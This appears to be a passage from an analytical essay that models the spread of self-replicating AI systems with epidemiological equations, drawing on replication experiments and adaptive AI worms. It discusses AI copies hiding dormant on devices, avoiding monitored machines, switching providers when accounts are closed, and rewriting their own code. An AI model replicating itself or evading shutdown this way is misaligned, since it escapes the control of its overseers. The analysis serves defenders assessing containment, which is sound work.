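A conventional worm exploits one or a few flaws that its author programmed it to use. Its pool, N, is the number of machines with such a flaw, and patching shrinks that number unless somebody rewrites the worm. An AI replicator that works out an attack for each machine has a pool that grows with its skill. Suppose three independent flaws each affect 10% of machines. A worm that uses one of them can infect 10% of machines, while a replicator that can use all three can infect 27%. If every owner then patches the first flaw, the worm has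 no machines left to infect, but the replicator can still infect 19%.

Newly published flaws add to the pool of susceptible hosts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the Toronto-led experiment in which an adaptive worm reached about 20 hosts in a week. The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after its AI model was trained. Given public information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A model of such a worm needs an inflow of susceptible hosts, much as measles models need births to supply new susceptible people.

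The SIR model assumes that a patched machine cannot be reinfected, which is reasonable for a worm that exploits one flaw. A self-copying AI may get back in through another weakness, so the SIS model, which allows reinfection, is the better starting point.

The need for suitable hardware narrows the pool again. If only one in 100 machines can run the model, the replicator in the example can set up copies on 0.27% of machines, far fewer than the simple worm's 10%. The Kimwolf botnet broke into two million devices, but that figure doesn't measure how many could run a model. Anthropic's test boxes had four gigabytes of memory, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury for such devices. But a skilled replicator could use devices that Kimwolf did not infect. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that security on thermostats and home cameras has historically been very weak.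 The Kimwolf figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how many machines a replicator could use.

Rented machines are not a pool of susceptible hosts. The term βi(1 − i) in the logistic equation describes infected hosts that come across uninfected ones, but increasingly meet other infected hosts as the infection spreads. A copy that rents a server orders it and pays for it, and the provider can buy more machines if demand is high. A shortage leads to a higher price or a longer wait, so the limit on growth belongs in the income equation and not in N.

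### Moving the weights

AI copies differ most visibly from worms in generation time. The table shows how long it would take to send Slammer, a small model and a very large model over two connections, assuming nothing else uses the link.

| What the parent sends | At 20 megabits per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 404 bytes | 0.16 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Small model, 5 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 7 minutes |
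| Very large model, 1 terabyte | 4.6 days | 22 hours |

The most common objection to comparing AI with worms is the size of AI models. Watkins, who raised it in Live Science, is right about the largest models, because transfer time alone limits their growth. If every copy has to send a terabyte through its own 100-megabit connection, the population can double at most once every 22 hours, even if every break-in is instant and successful. Copies that pooled their connections to complete one file at a time could reduce this to about 15 hours at best.

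A new machine could instead download the weights from a public repository, as some did in the Palisade tests. The parents' connections would then no longer matter, although the new machine would still have to receive the whole file. But the population would depend on a service run by someone else, who could remove the file or look for unusual downloads. Removing a popular open-weight model would inconvenience many legitimate users, and other sites might still have the file.

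The size objection is weakest for small models on slow hardware. Transferring five gigabytes takes 33 minutes at 20 megabits per second, while Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on television boxes takes at least 28 hours, so the transfer adds at most 2% to the generation time. A copy could slow the transfer to one megabit per second to make it less conspicuous and still finish in 11 hours. This would lengthen the generation time of a slow replicator by a much smaller proportion than that of a fast one.

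However, the small models can't yet complete the whole replication process. GLM-5.2, which completed Anthropic's replication test, takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware. The size objection therefore depends on models with enough skill to replicate also being large, which may change.

The same article calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years of work, even at 28 hours per device. But a growing population supplies more workers. If a copy needed two devices and 28 hours for each, the population would double every 56 hours. Starting from one copy, it would reach a million copies on two million devices in about seven weeks, provided that it lost none and always had a target. Losses and the search for targets are therefore better arguments against exponential growth than the total amount of work.

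Another kind of replicator copies itself without transferring the model's weights. A comment on the LessWrong post *personality self replicators* discusses replicators made up of a prompt and its surrounding software, which would run on whatever leading model they could access. They could switch models almost as easily as they change their prompts. The text they need to copy could be nearly as small as a computer worm, but the company that runs the model can cut off their access.

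Whatever the size of the file, a machine that is still receiving or installing a model is infected but can't yet infect others. Slammer's victims started scanning almost at once, so worm models could ignore this stage. Epidemiologists add a class of exposed hosts for it, which turns the SIR model into SEIR. *Complex responses to movement-based disease control*, a study of livestock diseases, uses the SEIR model as an example. If e and i are the exposed and infectious fractions, then early in an outbreak

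de/dt = βi − (α + δ)e, and di/dt = αe − δi,

where 1/α is the average time needed for set-up. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 per day and no delay, R0 is 5 and the number of copies doubles every 1.7 days. A two-day set-up lowers R0 only to 4.2, because a sixth of the new machines disappear before they are ready. But the doubling time rises to 3.3 days. A forecast based on R0 alone would miss most of the effect.

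This version applies when a machine downloads and installs the model while its parent moves on to other targets. If the parent has to supervise every step, the set-up time should be included in β, as in the earlier calculations for television boxes.

### Machines that only extend the worm's reach

In the Toronto experiment, five of the 33 hosts counted as GPU machines, and the other 28 relied on them to run the model. Guan and colleagues designed the system so that these 28 could switch to another GPU machine if one was overloaded or gone.

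An ordinary count of infections mixes the two types. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, explains that when groups of hosts differ, you have to track new infections in each group separately. The next-generation matrix is used for this. Its entry in row i and column j is the average number of new infections of type i that one infected host of type j causes over its lifetime. R0 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the factor by which infections eventually multiply each generation.

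Here is an example with invented numbers.

| New infections | Caused by one GPU machine | Caused by one helper |
|---|---|---|
| GPU machines | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Helpers | 4 | 0.5 |

Neither type can sustain an outbreak alone, but the two together can. On average, a GPU machine leads directly to only 0.6 other GPU machines, and a helper to only 0.5 other helpers. But one GPU machine also leads to helpers, which lead to more GPU machines. Starting from one GPU machine, the first generation has 0.6 new GPU machines and 4 new helpers, the second has 0.76 and 4.4, and the third has 0.90 and 5.2. Each generation eventually becomes 1.18 times as large as the one before, so R0 is 1.18 and the outbreak grows.

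Another way to measure spread is to count only GPU machines, since helpers don't count as copies. One GPU machine leads to 4 helpers directly, and to 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 once the helpers that follow from those are included. Each of the 8 captures 0.1 GPU machines on average, which adds 0.8 to the 0.6 that the original machine captures directly. One GPU machine therefore leads to 1.4 new ones. This number differs from R0 because it covers a longer chain of events, but the two are always both above 1 or both below 1.

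The matrix helps defenders decide where to concentrate. Halving the lifetime of GPU machines lowers R0 to 0.86, while halving the lifetime of helpers lowers it to 0.91. Either would end the outbreak, but there are nearly six new helpers for every new GPU machine, so finding the GPU machines would take far fewer clean-ups.

The strongest argument against using the matrix here is that helpers need GPU machines for as long as they are active. The calculation assumes that a helper always gets an answer from the model. If too many helpers share one GPU, each attacks more slowly and the entries in the table fall. The main Toronto runs did not test this limit, because a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network ran the model throughout. Guan and colleagues warn that the resulting propagation times may be too short. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up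 both the model and a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

Counting by type also lowers the earlier estimate of growth. If one outside machine ran the model at the start and all five GPU machines became full copies, the number of copies rose at most from one to six in a week. The average doubling time was then at least 2.7 days, compared with 1.6 days for all infected hosts.

Some machines are no use to a replicator, even as helpers, so breaking into them wastes effort. *Modelling West Nile virus transmission risk in Europe* counts mosquito bites on humans and other mammals as a similar loss for the virus, because these hosts don't pass it on. But a replicator may be able to check a machine's hardware before it spends hours on an attack, so the loss could be smaller than the share of unsuitable machines suggests.

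### One copy on many devices

A model can also be divided among several small devices, none of which could run it alone. Bailey objects in Engadget that such a system is "not like a worm or a virus". A divided copy may need all of its hosts to keep running, whereas a worm can survive on one.

Suppose a copy runs on m devices and captures a further devices a day. It needs m of them for a new copy, so it produces a/m copies a day. Each device drops out at rate δ. If the loss of any one stops the copy, the copy fails at rate mδ and lasts 1/(mδ) on average. The reproduction number is therefore

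R = (a/m) × 1/(mδ) = a/(m²δ).

Needing more devices lowers R in two ways, because a larger copy takes longer to reproduce and breaks down sooner. The table uses a = 2 and δ = 0.01 per day, so each device lasts 100 days on average. The last column assumes that a copy immediately replaces each device it loses with one it has captured. The population then grows or shrinks with its total number of devices, and R = a/(mδ).

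| Devices per copy (m) | R if any loss stops the copy | R if the copy replaces lost devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 13 |

When a copy runs on 15 devices with no replacements, one of them breaks after 6.7 days on average. By then the copy has captured only about 13 of the 15 devices its successor needs.

These values are illustrative, not estimates for real television boxes. The formula assumes that devices drop out independently and at a constant rate, that targets never run short, and that a copy captures devices at the same speed whatever its size. It also assumes that captured devices don't drop out while they wait, and that other copies can use them if the copy that captured them fails. If a failed copy's unfinished collection is lost instead, R for 15 devices falls from 0.9 to about 0.5.

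The assumed capture rate is also high. Anthropic's fastest estimate for Gemma4-26B-A4B is 71 hours per device, so a copy would capture only 0.34 devices a day if every device needed separate work. At that rate, with 15 devices per copy, R would be 0.15 if copies could not replace lost devices and 2.3 if they could. A forecaster would therefore need to know whether copies can replace lost devices, which Anthropic's tests did not measure.

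Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. This is true of the population as a whole, but a copy divided across several devices with no spares stops working if it loses any one of them. Clean-ups that remove devices at random could therefore do disproportionate damage. The devices holding a divided model must also communicate constantly for as long as the copy runs, whereas a small model only needs to be transferred once. Tom's Hardware expects this continuing traffic to make the activity easy to detect.

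### Rates that change during an outbreak

Congestion slowed the Slammer worm, but its program stayed the same as it spread and could not learn. AI copies can learn from notes left by earlier copies. *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian article in 24 Chasa, reports that such notes raised the success rate in Anthropic's tests from 45% to between 61% and 84%. If R rose in proportion and nothing else changed, an R of 0.7 before learning would become 0.95 to 1.3, so the population could either still die out or grow.

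Epidemiologists account for changing conditions by letting the reproduction number vary over time. R(t) is the average number of new copies that a copy starting at time t would produce if conditions stayed as they were at t. When the copying rate β and the removal rate δ change over time, R(t) = β(t)/δ(t), and the size of a small population is its starting size multiplied by e raised to the integral of β − δ over time. This part of epidemic theory carries over well to AI because it works whatever causes the rates to change. But past values of R(t) no longer determine future ones.

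Even the current value of R is hard to measure in a small outbreak. If investigators found that 10 copies had produced 12 new ones, they would estimate R at 1.2. But with ordinary random variation, the 95% interval would be about 0.6 to 2.1, so they could not tell whether the population was growing.

The assumption that infections are independent is also doubtful. In the Toronto experiment, copies shared their discoveries and divided the targets among themselves, which should have made each copy more effective. Yet Guan and colleagues report that growth was initially linear and then slowed. With independent infections and plentiful targets, twice as many infected hosts would have produced twice as many new infections in the same time. The worm may have taken the easy machines first, or the attempts may have taken so long that growth had no time to accelerate within a network of 33 hosts,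 but the averages don't show which explanation is right.

Linear growth makes a fixed doubling time misleading, as it did for PC viruses. At a steady rate of 20 new hosts a week, the number infected would double from one to two in about eight hours, but from ten to 20 in three and a half days. Neither figure would be a sound basis for forecasting spread on the internet. If copies instead become more successful as their number rises, there may be a critical group size above which growth could speed up.

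A replicator could also wait before spreading. Suppose 100 copies lie hidden on household devices for 90 days, make no new copies, and drop out at 1% a day. About 41 are left at the end. If those then double every three days, there are 42,000 a month later. An observer measuring R during the quiet period would have found it to be zero.

If 10% of the waiting copies were removed each day, however, all 100 would almost certainly be gone within 90 days. Running one copy on a rented GPU for that long would also cost about $4,300 at $2 an hour. Long quiet periods are therefore most plausible on neglected devices and least plausible on rented GPUs.

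A quiet period proves little even if no copy waits on purpose, because chance ends many outbreaks early. In the constant-rate model, a line of copies with an R of 3 dies out one time in three. Dying out is more likely if a few copies produce most of the successors. *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses a dispersion parameter, k, to measure this unevenness. A k below 1 means most individuals infect few others or none while a few infect many, and values for COVID-19 are roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. The constant-rate model corresponds to a k of 1. With the same R of 3 but a k of 0.2, the chance that a line dies out rises from 33% to 72%.

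AI copies might well be this uneven, since some would run on powerful servers and others on slow devices. Suppose five separate replicators had escaped and all died out. If R were 3, the chance of this in the constant-rate model would be only about 1 in 240, so it would be strong evidence for a lower R. With the same R and a k of 0.2, the chance would be about 1 in 5.

### Planning without goals in the equations

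The equations do not include goals. A measles virus has no aims, and its R0 is just the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Similarly, R for an AI system doesn't depend on whether the system copies itself because a person told it to or because it decided to. The framework can still be useful because, as Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School told Live Science, the system in the Palisade tests is "more a worm with a planner attached".

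Goals affect the number of copies by determining what share of them try to replicate. If half do something else, R is half as high. Air and colleagues distinguish a system's propensity to replicate from its capability, and tested only capability. They cite work by Zhang and others in which more than half of the language models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. When Air and colleagues ran a chain of copies on rented machines, each copy forwarded the original prompt to the next. The copies therefore inherited their goal as text, and one that failed to pass it on would have ended the chain even if the weights had been copied perfectly.

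Planning changes the model's parameters. A copy that chooses promising targets wastes fewer attempts, and one that avoids closely monitored machines may last longer. Sellke and colleagues proposed containing worms by limiting the number of scans each host can make. With a limit of 5,000 scans, a worm like Code Red has a reproduction number of 0.42. If better targeting made each contact ten times as likely to succeed, the reproduction number under the same limit would be 4.2.

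Copies may also respond to the defence. If one provider starts closing accounts quickly, they could move to another, so a removal rate measured before a campaign may not hold during it. Earlier worms could also adapt somewhat, but only when people rewrote them. The Toronto worm sometimes changed its own code after failed attempts, although nobody had told it to improve itself.

The effect of planning is easy to exaggerate. Planning takes time and computing power, both of which are scarce on cheap devices. In about two thirds of the failed break-ins in the Toronto tests, the AI chose a suitable approach but made errors in carrying it out, so better execution would have helped that worm more than a cleverer strategy.

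Researchers have applied infection equations more directly to harmful messages that pass between AI agents, treating the agents as hosts. *AgentWorm* (2026) obtains an R0 of 21 to 32 from an SIS model in which every agent has the same number of contacts. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests how readily agents adopt unsafe behaviour but does not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak. These models describe changes in existing agents' behaviour, so their reproduction numbers can't be used to forecast the number of copies.

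### Accounts and mixed strategies

The two kinds of spread overlap when agents recruit other agents or use stolen accounts, since both add units in Crawley and Tanaka's model. For stolen accounts, an epidemic model would naturally treat each account, rather than each copy, as an individual, because one account may support many copies and all of them stop when its owner or the company revokes access.

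Suppose an account supports 20 copies for three days, and each copy finds a new usable account once every 100 days on average. The reproduction number per account is 20 × 3/100, or 0.6. If companies took six days to revoke access, the reproduction number would be 1.2. A branching process suits this case because the number of accounts may be small and chance matters a great deal. But the accounts are not independent if they belong to the same company, which may be able to block them all once it recognises the pattern.

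A replicator may spread by more than one method. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Cybernews, told readers to expect agents on "all types of hardware", some of them outside human control. The next-generation matrix can include several routes of spread. *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus* divides its matrix into blocks for sexual and nonsexual contacts, because the infections a person causes depend partly on how that person caught the virus. For AI, the two groups could be copies on hacked machines and copies on rented ones.

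Suppose a hacked copy leads to an average of 0.6 hacked copies and 0.3 rented ones, while a rented copy leads to 1 hacked copy and 0.5 rented ones. Copies that used only one method would die out, but R0 for the two methods combined is 1.1. Testing hacking and earning money separately would miss this. A weakness of the matrix here is that copies could switch methods when one stopped working, which would change its entries.

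| How copies spread | Most suitable model | What limits growth | Where the model is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked devices | SIS with an exposed class; next-generation matrix if only some machines can run the model | Machines with a usable weakness and enough memory | New flaws and growing skill change the pool |
| Rented computers | Birth–death process with the income equation | Income, rental prices and the supply of GPUs | Price rises and account closures affect many copies at once |
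| Stolen accounts | Branching process that counts accounts | Credit on the accounts and the time until somebody revokes access | One company may be able to stop most copies together |
| Mixed strategies | Next-generation matrix with a block for each route | Success on each route and movement between routes | Copies may change routes in response to defenders |
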